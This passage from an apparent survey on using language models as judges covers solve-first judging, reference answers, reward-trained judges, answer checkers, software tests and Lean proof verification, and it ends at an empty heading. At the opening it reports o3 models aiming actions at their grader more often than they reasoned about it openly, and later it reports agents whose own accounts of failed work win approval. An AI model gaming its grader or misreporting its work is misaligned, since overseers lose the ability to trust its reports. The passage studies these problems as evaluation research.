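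The o3 results come from a single training run, and the invented documents may have affected more than the intended belief. Both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises in the early version, probably because they drew attention to honesty. The transcripts still support the main finding. In evaluations designed to provoke reward-seeking, the two o3 versions took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42% of cases, but reasoned openly about the grader in only 30% to 32%.

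Højmark and colleagues did not compare kinds of reward, so their results don't show that pairwise judges cause reward-seeking. The grader in their documents was an automatic code grader of the kind used with checkable rewards. Replacing a judge with an answer check may therefore leave reward-seeking in place but change the behavior it leads to. A reward-seeking model can gain reward by writing confident headings if a judge favors them, but with a sound answer check it has to get the answer right or find a flaw in the check.

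## Trials of better judging: having the judge solve the problem first or giving it the answer

A judge can create its own answer check by solving the problem before it reads either response. The full procedure has four steps:

1. Give the judge the question alone and have it work out an answer.
2. Extract the final answer from each response.
3. Compare the three answers. If exactly one response agrees with the judge, it is the provisional winner.
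4. Only then show the judge both arguments, so that it can look for the mistake in the losing response and decide any pairs that step 3 left open.

In the cyclist problem, a judge that has already worked out 15 km/h has little reason to trust a "Verify the result" section that arrives at 20 km/h. Length, layout and tone can still influence the judge's verdict, but not the answer it has already written down.

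Suppose a judge solves 60% of the questions correctly, and exactly one response in each pair is right. When the judge's answer is wrong, it may match the wrong response, which the judge then picks. If it matches neither response, the judge guesses. The table shows the outcomes for 100 pairs.

| The judge's own answer | Correct verdicts | Pairs if a quarter of its errors match the wrong response | Pairs if three quarters match |
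|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the correct response | all | 60 | 60 |
| Agrees with the wrong response | none | 10 | 30 |
| Agrees with neither | half | 30 | 10 |
| **Total correct verdicts** | | **75** | **65** |

In general, if the judge solves a share *p* of the questions and a share *m* of its errors match the wrong response, its accuracy is

$$p+\frac{(1-p)(1-m)}{2}$$

The judge solves the problems equally well in both columns, so the ten-point difference comes entirely from shared errors. Presentation matters less, because even if attractive wording led the judge to the wrong response every time its own answer matched neither response, the judge would still be right 60% of the time.

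Shared errors are also harder to notice, because they look like successful checks. When the judge's answer matches neither response, an evaluator can at least send the pair to a person. Shared errors are likely when a particular mistake is easy to make, such as averaging the cyclist's two speeds, or when the judge also wrote the responses. On a yes-or-no question every error is shared, so the judge picks the correct response only as often as it solves the problem correctly.

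### The judge's own answer as a reference

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 judges mathematics answers better when it solves the question first. They took ten questions, each with one response from LLaMA-13B and one from Vicuna-13B, and had GPT-4 judge every pair in both orders. They counted a failure whenever GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct. With the default prompt, it failed in 14 of 20 judgments. Telling it to solve the question first, within the same prompt, reduced the failures to six. When GPT-4 solved the question in a separate call and then received its own answer as a reference, it failed in three.

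GPT-4 could work out everything in the reference for itself, but to write the reference it solved the question without seeing the responses. When it could see them, it often repeated their mistakes in its own working. Twenty judgments on ten questions are too few to show that 3 failures are better than 6, but the drop from 14 to 3 is hard to attribute to chance.

Using the judge's own answer also makes its skill as a solver more important. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) had 11 models mark single answers as correct or incorrect across 21 tasks. The models seemed to mark far better on questions they could answer themselves. On MMLU-Pro, for example, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 score of 88.8% on questions it had answered correctly and 32.7% on the others. F1 combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of right answers that the judge accepts.

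That comparison is misleading, because F1 depends heavily on how many of the answers are right. A judge that accepted everything would have an F1 of 89% if 80% of the answers were right and 33% if only 20% were. Other models also tend to fail the questions that the judge fails, so much of the gap could arise even if the judge checked nothing. These judges accepted too many answers, by 11 to 22 percentage points on average. Once Lin and colleagues controlled for whether the answer was right, solving a question correlated only weakly with judging it correctly. Giving each judge its own answer as a reference raised that correlation by an average of 0.35. An evaluator who uses this method can therefore choose a judge largely by how well it solves the problems.

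### References written by people

A reference answer from a reliable outside source avoids the judge's own errors. For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had financial professionals write 160 business and finance questions with worked answers. The researchers added the 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, counting each turn separately. GPT-4 had written the reference answers for those 40 questions, and 15 of them had a wrong result or invalid reasoning, which the researchers corrected.

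Six models answered all 200 questions, and experts marked the answers. The researchers built 604 pairs from these, each with one correct and one incorrect answer from different models. Five of the six models judged each pair in both orders, and two contradictory verdicts counted as a tie. The table shows their agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa.

| Judge | Whether it had answered the question correctly | No reference | Its own answer | Human-written reference |
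|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | no | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | yes | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | no | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | yes | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 | no | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | yes | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | no | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | yes | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | no | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

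Giving a judge its own answer helped on the questions it had answered correctly and never helped on the others. GPT-4o's kappa rose by 0.08 on the questions it had answered correctly and fell by 0.14 on the rest. These figures suggest that supplying its own answer helps overall only if it can solve about two thirds of the questions, though this threshold is very rough because the uncertainty in the kappas is about as large as the gain. GPT-4o had solved 68% of the finance questions and 75% of the MT-Bench questions.

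Human-written references helped every judge on both groups of questions. With them, even the small Qwen 2.5 7B could judge better than GPT-4o did without a reference. The answer pairs were easier than JudgeBench's, though, because they came from models of very different ability.

A reference's correctness matters more than whether a person wrote it. On questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' overall kappa was 0.69 with human-written references, 0.61 with GPT-4o's expert-verified answers, and 0.46 without a reference. Krumdick and colleagues therefore recommend at least having a person check model-written references. However, they found that references written by the judge itself increased its tendency to overrate its own answers.

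Each question and reference took about an hour to write, clean up and verify. That is slow, but a single reference can be used to judge every response to its question, including all 15 pairs of responses from six models. A reference can also make a judge more accurate than the model it evaluates, in which case the limit that Dorner and colleagues proved no longer applies. An hour spent on a reference may therefore save more labelling than an hour spent marking individual answers.

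When *S2J* gave the true answers to judges of very different ability, their accuracy converged at about 95%. Some of the remaining errors may come from faulty labels, and others from mistakes in comparing a response with the true answer.

### When the reference is wrong

Krumdick and colleagues also edited correct references to contain a mistake that changed the final answer. Kappa fell to 0.21, below the 0.46 without any reference. Part of this fall comes from judges following instructions, since a judge that follows a wrong reference has to reject correct answers. Some judges noticed the mistake and graded by their own answer. But when judges accepted a response that contradicted the reference, it was usually because they reasoned badly, for example by claiming that the two agreed.

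Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) measured how often judges override a wrong reference in *Judging Against the Reference*. They took factual questions from four datasets and replaced the true reference with a false one, sometimes an arbitrary name or term of the same type. The judge then graded two answers separately, one matching the true reference and one matching the false one. They instructed it to grade only by the reference it received, so its accuracy here measures how often it followed that instruction. The table shows results for arbitrary replacements on SciQ, a set of science questions, and PopQA, which has mostly "who" questions.

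| Judge | SciQ, true reference | SciQ, false reference | PopQA, true reference | PopQA, false reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 99.2% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 98.0% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 99.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.7% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.7% | 99.3% |

With a false reference, a judge that relied only on its memory would score zero, since it would accept the true answer and reject the false one. A judge that rejected both answers would score 50%, close to what GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B scored on SciQ. Most of their errors were probably rejections of answers that matched the false reference, because accuracy fell most sharply on those answers.

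The judges had understood the task, since the drop almost disappeared when the false reference matched the judge's own belief. Asking for step-by-step reasoning, adding examples or giving more detailed instructions didn't eliminate the drop.

Overriding the reference is a fault only when the reference is right. If a fact has changed since the judge's training, the judge should follow the reference. But if the reference is wrong, a judge that follows it repeats the mistake. GPT-5 followed false references almost perfectly, so the accuracy of the reference matters even more with judges like it. In the cyclist problem, such a judge would probably prefer the wrong response if the reference gave 20 km/h. This extrapolates from Lee and colleagues' tests, which used short factual answers, and a judge may be more willing to challenge a reference when it can see a faulty calculation.

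### Analysing each response alone

A judge comparing two responses can choose the worse one even after recognising its mistake. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) examined 100 wrong verdicts from a judge that had listed each response's strengths and weaknesses. In 64 cases, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the response it went on to choose. The judge appears to have been GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is weak by today's standards, but the result distinguishes missing an error from finding it and giving it too little weight.

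Some recent prompts deal with the second kind by ranking the criteria. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) gives all its judges the same rubric, which puts correctness of facts, reasoning and final answer first, instructions second and helpfulness third. The rubric also forbids rewarding length, formatting or a confident tone by themselves. *J-Zero* (2026) uses a prompt that first classifies the question. For mathematics, the prompt makes the final answer the main criterion and tells the judge to work out the answer itself, though a judge following either prompt must still be able to find the error.

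In PRePair, a method from Jeong and colleagues, the judge first analyses each response in a separate call, without seeing the other, and then compares the two given both analyses. They tested it on 319 adversarial pairs from LLMBar and on MT-Bench. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Judge and test | Separate scores | Direct comparison | PRePair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, LLMBar | 52.4 | 36.1 | 54.2 |
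| GPT-4o-mini, LLMBar | 78.1 | 68.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4, LLMBar | 82.8 | 77.7 | 80.9 |
| GPT-4o, LLMBar | 87.8 | 85.9 | 86.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, MT-Bench | 51.6 | 60.7 | 61.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, MT-Bench | 61.7 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| GPT-4, MT-Bench | 54.6 | 67.9 | 65.3 |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 52.3 | 69.4 | 69.5 |

Direct comparison did worse than separate scoring on every LLMBar row, which supports the claim that putting two responses side by side can amplify a bias. PRePair recovered the loss for the weaker judges and barely affected GPT-4o, which had lost only two points. The paper's headline improvement of 24.5% across six judges is relative to their original scores, and the average gain is 11 percentage points. That average may be too high, because it includes a 22-point gain for Llama 3.1 8B. The paper gives two different figures for Llama's direct comparisons, and using the other one would reduce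 its gain to nine points.

The benefit seems to come from analyzing each response without seeing the other. When GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote separate analyses with both responses in view, it reached only 37.6% on LLMBar. Similarly, in the 2023 result, GPT-4 solved problems better before it had seen anyone else's answer.

On ordinary pairs, direct comparison works better than scoring each answer separately. Ties in the separate scores may explain much of its advantage on MT-Bench, but it was also more accurate on 358 chat pairs from RewardBench, where a finer scoring method made ties unlikely. GPT-4 judged 95.8% of those pairs correctly by comparing and 88.6% by scoring, while GPT-4o judged 93.9% correctly by comparing and 90.2% by scoring. In the work on *V1* described earlier, comparison also helped models choose among their own solutions to mathematics and code problems. Comparison may help partly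 because a conflict between two answers shows that at least one is wrong and where they diverge, a warning the judge wouldn't get from reading the long cyclist response alone.

LLMBar tests instruction following, so PRePair's gains there don't show that it would help with mathematics. A judge can miss the false premise in the cyclist response whether it analyzes the responses separately or together. PRePair needs an extra call for each response, but an evaluator can store the analyses and reuse them. Comparing all 120 pairs among 16 solutions then takes 136 calls, or 256 if the judge compares each pair in both orders.

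### Reasoning before the verdict

A reasoning model may solve the problem before judging without being told to. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* compared this built-in reasoning with several alternatives that seem to need less computation. The table shows results for Qwen 3 4B on the reasoning pairs in RewardBench and the computation each method needed relative to the plain prompt.

| Method | Accuracy | Computation |
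|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 77.1% | 1.00 |
| Combining repeated runs | 77.8% | 3.00 |
| Written rubric | 78.5% | 1.26 |
| Seven worked examples | 79.2% | 8.74 |
| Reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 1.55 |
| Built-in reasoning | 96.1% | 2.45 |

Reasoning added 19 points for about two and a half times the computation. Giving the judge a reference answer was the next best option, although its computation figure probably leaves out what Claude used to write the answer. Rubrics did better than reasoning on safety questions, where the verdict depends on a policy that the judge can't work out by thinking. Reasoning also needs a capable enough model. Qwen 3 0.6B stayed below 50% on the hard chat questions even with reasoning on.

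The same study tested whether reasoning protects a judge from irrelevant changes. When another model made the rejected response longer, the judge's verdict stayed the same 83.5% of the time with reasoning and 73.9% without. The average across six kinds of change, including the order of the responses and false claims about what most people prefer, was about 91% with reasoning and about 85% without.

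The length figures average two quite different groups of questions. Reasoning raised consistency from 59.5% to 71.9% on hard chat questions and from 88.3% to 95.1% on reasoning questions. The reasoning questions come close to the direct test of padding only the wrong solution, and they suggest that padding changes few verdicts once a judge has worked through the problem. But consistency doesn't show whether the changed verdicts favored the longer response, and the model is small.

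Length may not have been the main cause of those changes. Without reasoning, Qwen changed 15.6% of its verdicts on reasoning questions after the researchers added an irrelevant sentence, such as one about volunteering at an animal shelter. It changed 11.7% after they lengthened the rejected response. So its verdicts seem to have been easy to change in general, and reasoning made them more stable against both edits.

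The benefit may not extend to questions without a definite answer. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) gave seven models 30 management scenarios, each in two versions that differed only in an irrelevant detail, such as a number mentioned beforehand. Each model chose from a numbered scale, and Kraishan measured bias by how far the detail moved its choice, as a share of the whole scale.

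Reasoning models were no less biased than comparable models without reasoning. Their average shift was 0.031 larger, with a 95% interval from −0.010 to 0.074, so there may be no difference. Bias also did not reliably decline as models reasoned for longer, but reasoning length varied little for some models. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens whether its limit was 1,024 or 8,192, which makes it a poor test of the effect of long reasoning.

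These results are compatible with the gains on RewardBench. When a problem has a checkable answer, reasoning can increase *c*, the evidence from checking, until presentation hardly matters. A management estimate gives the model much less to check. Kraishan also found that having models restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced the shift in their answers toward an irrelevant number in all five scenarios that tested it (*p* = 0.057). Five scenarios are suggestive at best, and none involved comparing two responses.

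### Judges trained on pairs with known answers

Training can also teach a judge to reason before its verdict, usually through reinforcement learning on pairs in which the better response is already labeled. The judge writes out its reasoning and a verdict, and receives a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. RM-R1, RRM, J1 and JudgeLRM, all from 2025, work broadly this way.

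Rewarding only the verdict can reinforce bad reasoning. A judge that guesses earns the reward half the time, and one that prefers the longer response earns it whenever that response is better. *S2J* therefore splits the reward. The judge first writes its own solution and earns 0.5 if that is correct, then earns another 0.5 for a correct verdict. Guessing the verdict without solving the problem earns a quarter of the maximum on average instead of half. For questions without an answer key, a separate reward model scores the judge's solution.

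The table compares judges built on 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 models. PPE Correctness contains pairs of right and wrong responses, and PPE Preference contains human preferences. The last column averages the scores on these two benchmarks and two others.

| Judge | Training pairs | PPE Correctness | PPE Preference | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, untrained as a judge | – | 56.7% | 60.4% | 66.9% |
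| RM-R1, from Qwen 2.5 7B | 72,700 | 62.0% | 65.2% | 71.3% |
| RM-R1, from a DeepSeek-R1 distillation | 74,000 | 64.7% | 53.5% | 66.0% |
| RRM | 112,000 | 64.6% | 58.8% | 68.4% |
| S2J | 20,000 | 65.5% | 64.3% | 72.7% |

All the trained judges beat the untrained one on correctness. S2J leads RRM and the better version of RM-R1 by less than one point on that measure, which could be chance, but it used far fewer training pairs and predicted human preferences much better. The version of RM-R1 that was better at recognising right answers was much worse than the other version at predicting what people like.

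The split reward reduced the error it targeted. Before training, Qwen misjudged 37.3% of the problems it could solve. Training with both rewards lowered that share by 16.2%, compared with 6.9% when only the verdict was rewarded (both figures are apparently percentage points). Many such errors remain, perhaps partly because the judge still sees both responses while solving the problem.

*J-Zero* trains a model to set problems, solve them and judge the solutions, starting without any data. It needs no labelled pairs, but shared errors become a greater concern. If the same model writes the problem, the solution and the verdict, its mistakes can persist through all three stages unless something outside the model reveals them.

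### A second model as auditor

One way to reduce shared errors is to involve a different model. In *Chain-of-Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5 72B answer multiple-choice questions on mathematics, chemistry, history and psychology. Each prompt contained a misleading cue, such as a false expert endorsement or the user's own mistaken opinion. A second model, whose instructions didn't mention bias, then read the question, the cue and Qwen's full reasoning, and gave the final answer.

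Different auditors did best with different cues. The table shows the share of final answers that were correct. Kimi-K2.5 did well alone but badly as an auditor.

| Cue | GPT-4o as auditor | Kimi-K2.5 as auditor | Kimi-K2.5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim about the majority's choice | 88.7% | 40.0% | 87.5% |
| Expert endorsement | 82.8% | 50.0% | 82.0% |
| User's opinion | 64.0% | – | 88.0% |

When the user stated an opinion, auditing by GPT-4o didn't improve on the 65.5% accuracy Qwen reached alone. GLM-5 was the best auditor for that cue, at 89.0%. Choosing the auditor according to the cue gave 88.4% accuracy over four kinds of cue, compared with 82.4% for always using GPT-4o and 80.5% for no audit. But the evaluator must know in advance which kind of cue a prompt contains, and often won't.

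Replacing Qwen with Kimi-K2.5 might work just as well. Kimi-K2.5 alone averaged about 88.6% over the same four cues, with one call instead of two. Wang and colleagues designed the audit for organisations that can't change their main judge, for example because of a contract or data rules, so the audit can still be useful there. But an evaluator who can choose any judge should first test the stronger model alone.

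Kimi's results as an auditor are hard to explain. With the expert endorsement, Qwen alone was right 66.5% of the time and Kimi alone 82.0%, but when Kimi audited Qwen, accuracy was only 50.0%. Copying Qwen's answers would have given 66.5%, so deference can't be the whole cause. How well a model resists a cue when working alone therefore doesn't predict how well it will correct another model's reasoning. All these tests used multiple-choice questions, and the study's only pairwise tests used preference data, so they don't measure how well an auditor would correct a verdict between two derivations. For that task, the auditor could work out its own answer before reading the first judge's reasoning, as in the solve-first procedure.

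## Checking outside the comparison: answer matching, software tests and proof grading

When one language model audits another, the result is still a model's opinion. For many reasoning questions, an evaluator can instead test each response separately against an answer key, a set of software tests or a formal system of logic, without judging which reads better. Headings and a confident tone don't affect the result when a program checks only the final number.

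### Matching a final answer

To match answers, a program extracts the final answer from a response, converts it to a standard form and compares it with the key. If the two agree and the key is right, the response ends in the right answer. In the cyclist problem, 15 km/h passes and 20 km/h fails.

The usual error is to reject a right answer because of its form. Huang, Zeng and colleagues point out in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) that a program with hand-written rules may not recognise "3 hours" as equal to "180 minutes", or 0.5π as equal to 90° in a geometry problem. *TinyV* (2025) lists even smaller differences, such as a plus sign before an infinity symbol. Tan and colleagues had to filter out similar cases when they built JudgeBench.

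Huang and colleagues tested three widely used matching programs. More than 99% of the answers the programs accepted were right, but on average the programs accepted only 86% of the right answers. That share fell to 78% on a difficult mathematics collection and below 60% on general science questions. It was also lower for answers from stronger models, which solve more of the questions with complicated answers. The researchers used GPT-4o to label which answers were right, and its labels agreed closely with people's on a sample of 1,000 (kappa of 0.93).

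The program's settings matter too. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an audit by Xin in which four configurations of common programs accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten but equivalent answers. Wrong acceptances were rarer than wrong rejections, though one configuration accepted answers that were off by one whenever the right answer was 10,000 or more.

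A language model can match answers more flexibly. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare answers with the key, so that "all real numbers except −4" could match the same set in interval notation. It agreed with human graders on 791 of 800 answers, and in eight of its nine errors it rejected a right answer.

Other models do much worse. Gupta and Joshi cite figures from Cai and colleagues on a set of 500 competition problems. A rule-based program rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

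Suppose both checkers have these error rates, their errors are independent, and exactly one response in each pair is right. The rule-based program picks the right response in 90% of pairs and leaves 10% undecided. The language model picks the right response in 56% and the wrong one in 5%, and leaves 39% undecided. An evaluator can pass undecided pairs to a judge or a person, so a checker that is too strict does less harm here than one that is too lenient. Huang and colleagues combined the two methods by having a language model recheck only the answers that the rules rejected. This accepted about three percentage points more of the right answers than the rules alone, and over 98% of accepted answers were still right.

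### Running code against tests

A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. Passing shows the program works on that input, but it may fail on others. Suppose a program for the cyclist problem averages the two speeds. It passes a test with 20 km/h in both directions, where the expected output is 20 km/h. It would also pass any other test with equal speeds, so only a test with different speeds, such as 10 and 30 km/h, would expose the mistake.

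Gaps like this are common in published tests. Gupta and Joshi report that measured success rates on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, fell by up to 28.9% when researchers expanded its tests to 80 times their original number.

The same problem affects larger programs. In the SWE-bench benchmark, models fix real faults in open-source Python projects, and a fix counts if it passes the projects' own tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that some incorrect fixes passed all the developers' tests. It attributes 36.4% of the certainly incorrect fixes to faulty extra changes in the program's behaviour.

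*SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthens such tests in two stages. It first finds code that a fix affects but the tests never run, and writes tests for it. Then it creates plausible but wrong fixes that pass the existing tests, and writes tests that reject them.

Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 of the 500 problems in a version of SWE-bench that experts had already screened. OpenAI's o3 had failed to solve these 138 consistently in 64 attempts. Experienced engineers found serious faults in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of them. These roughly 82 problems make up 16% of the full set, and the problems the engineers didn't examine may have faults too.

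In one case, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which did not appear in the problem description. A model could fix the fault correctly and still fail the tests because it had chosen another name. In another case, the description covered one fault but the tests covered three. If a pairwise evaluation used such tests, a worse fix could win because it happened to use the expected name.

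Adding tests doesn't always help, because the new tests may be wrong too. In Zhang's study of another benchmark, MBPP, cited by Gupta and Joshi, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that extended tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of these programs were wrong. In an audit by Rajan, 61.9% of the tests that language models wrote to repair weak test suites rejected the known correct solution.

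When an agent makes a booking or edits a file, the equivalent of a test is to check the booking or file itself. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that judges that rely on an agent's own account of its work approve failed work more often than the evidence warrants.

### Formal proof checkers

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Its kernel, a small trusted program, checks that every step of a proof follows the rules of logic. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement is a theorem, no matter how well or badly the proof is written. But someone has to translate the original problem into that formal statement, and the kernel can't check whether the translation matches the original.

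In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and division by zero also gives zero. If a translator declares a variable as a natural number when the original problem allows any integer, the Lean version may therefore be a different problem.

In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) searched five Lean benchmarks and their variants for such faults. Automatic checks produced 4,833 warnings, and for 398 of them a computer could certify the fault, for example with a counterexample to the supposed theorem. These totals count copies of the same benchmark separately. In one exercise, the translator had left out the condition that a space is finite-dimensional. Another problem asked for a proof of an inequality and for when the two sides are equal, but the formal version covered only the inequality, so a system could get full credit without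 finding the cases of equality.

Faulty statements can lower scores as well as raise them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 statements that were impossible to prove as written. Two proving systems solved none of them, but after the researchers corrected the statements, one system solved three and the other solved two.

Language models can help find bad translations, but people still have to review their warnings. On 92 problems with known faults, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the mismatches, but only 24% of its warnings were right. A formal check therefore replaces judging a proof with judging a statement, which is a shorter task but can still go wrong.

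It did go wrong in November 2025, when Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof for Problem 124 on a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In the discussion that Nguyễn (2025) opened under the title *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard first asked for someone to confirm the formal statement. The statement turned out to be easier than the intended problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues class this as a faulty translation. But Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that Erdős himself had omitted a key hypothesis, without which the problem follows from a known result. A formal statement can therefore match the written problem and still differ from what the problem's author meant.

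### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A famous result from October 2026 shows how researchers now combine formal and human checks. The problem 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2<sup>*cn*</sup> for some fixed *c* > 0, where *n* is the number of variables. OpenAI's AI refuted it with an algorithm that takes time

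$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\,2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

where *m* is the number of conditions. The exponent eventually falls below any fixed multiple of *n*, which contradicts the hypothesis.

OpenAI released the paper with a machine-checked Lean proof. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound than the paper does. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider checked whether the formal statement still expressed the intended result, without judging the proof. Szeider found that it did, and that its bound was low enough to refute the hypothesis.

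Fortnow had not verified the proof but considered it safe to assume that the hypothesis is false. Two other researchers had already posted simpler proofs. A Lean proof doesn't necessarily make the argument easy to understand, and OpenAI also arranged for Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams to verify and study it.

The theorem doesn't make 3-SAT easier in practice. Szeider calculated that the algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses, far more than any computer can store.

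Lean has become a common check on such results. Quanta Magazine reports that it also verified OpenAI's September 2026 result that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can "blow up". A 2026 benchmark from Epoch AI uses 68 Erdős problems that were open when the benchmark was first compiled, and supplies a Lean statement for each.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Answer matching accepts a correct answer no matter how the response reached it. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a problem that asked only for the sum of two numbers. A response that found the wrong two numbers still passed, because 9 + 20 and 7 + 22 are both 29. In another case, a response solved a wrong equation, got −827, and gave the correct answer, 73, in the next step.

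Correct answers without valid reasoning are more common when an answer is easy to guess. Suppose 60% of responses to a yes-or-no question reason correctly and the other 40% guess. Half of the guesses are right, so 80% of responses have the right answer, and a quarter of those reached it without valid reasoning. If the answer were a six-digit number, hardly any of the guesses would be correct.

Asking a judge to check the steps doesn't guarantee that it will. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) planted errors in 720 solutions and had three models decide whether the reasoning was sound. Planted errors that left the final answer right barely changed how often the judges accepted a solution. When the researchers changed only the final number, acceptance fell to 18% for one judge, V4-Flash, and 34% for another, Qwen3.6. When they put the same wrong value throughout the reasoning, acceptance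 rose to 25% and 54%, although more of the solution was now wrong. These judges seem to have relied mainly on the final answer and on whether it matched the lines before it.

Checking the final answer is usually enough for a one-off calculation whose answer is hard to guess. A student's solution also needs its steps checked, because the student will use the method again on problems where it may fail. Solutions used as training data need the same check, because rewarding the final answer also reinforces any invalid steps that led to it. Proofs need it too, because the steps are the required answer.

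### Grading written proofs

A written proof has no final answer to match, because the problem usually states the conclusion and a bad proof can end with the same line as a good one. A model's claim of success is also poor evidence that its proof is correct. When *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) tested language models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, the models almost always claimed to have solved the problem. The model o3-mini frequently skipped essential steps by calling them "trivial".

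Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, studied what a grader needs to mark proofs well. They had three models each write a proof for every one of 145 competition problems, 435 proofs in all. Gemini 2.5 Pro used reference solutions to write a marking scheme for each problem, listing the steps that earn points and the mistakes that lose them. Experts then marked every proof from 0 to 7, giving credit for valid approaches outside the scheme. When two or more experts marked the same proof, they were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

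The researchers then had six language models mark the proofs with different amounts of help. The table shows five of them. Average error is the typical distance from the experts' mark, and a positive bias means the model's marks were too high.

| Grader | Average error, no help | Bias, no help | Average error, with scheme | Bias, with scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | +0.92 | 1.07 | −0.38 |
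| GPT-5 | 1.71 | +1.03 | 1.02 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | +1.50 | 1.14 | +0.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | +2.58 | 1.30 | +0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | +2.61 | 1.83 | +1.00 |

Without help, every grader gave too many marks. The scheme removed most of this excess and more than halved DeepSeek-R1's error. A reference solution alone helped DeepSeek-R1 much less, reducing its average error only from 2.84 to 2.74. A grader with a correct proof to read still has to work out which steps are essential and whether a different argument supplies them.

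Luong and colleagues released a larger test, IMO-GradingBench, with 1,000 expert-marked proofs in four roughly equal classes from "correct" to "incorrect". *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) tested pass-or-fail verdicts on AI-written proofs. The best cheap open models matched leading commercial ones at 1% to 10% of the cost. Requiring a unanimous vote to accept a proof let through fewer bad proofs than a majority vote did, but rejected more good ones.

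Like a pairwise judge, an automatic grader can rank models well but still misjudge single proofs. The average scores that Luong and colleagues' grader gave to whole models had correlations with experts' scores of 0.96 on easier problems and 0.93 on harder ones, but the researchers still relied on human experts for their main results on proofs.

Automatic graders are also sometimes too strict. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025) describes a judge that called a proof incomplete because it used a known theorem that the problem hadn't mentioned. Human graders can do the same if they compare a proof too closely with a reference solution. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of university-level proofs, therefore told its experts to give full credit for any complete argument. Two experts marked each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. Language models gave higher marks than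 the experts did, but bias towards proofs from their own model family explained very little of the difference.

### Marking each proof or choosing between two

Ma and colleagues also tested graders on picking the best of 16 proofs of the same problem. Their best grader used a reference solution and a marking scheme, and combined several runs. The experts gave the proofs it picked an average of 4.14 points out of 7. Proofs picked by a simple pass-or-fail grader averaged 2.48, and always picking the best proof would have averaged 4.62. Marking also beat a knockout tournament in which a judge chose between two proofs at a time.

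This seems to contradict the finding by Singh and colleagues, who attributed the advantage of comparison to the lack of a stable scale for single solutions, but a marking scheme supplies such a scale. An evaluator could also give the scheme to a pairwise judge, so some of the apparent advantage of marking proofs separately may come from the scheme itself.

Marks also show how complete a proof is, which a tournament win doesn't. Even always picking the best of the 16 proofs gave an average well under full marks, so the best one available is often incomplete and might earn, for example, 3 out of 7.

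### Training a grader to name the error

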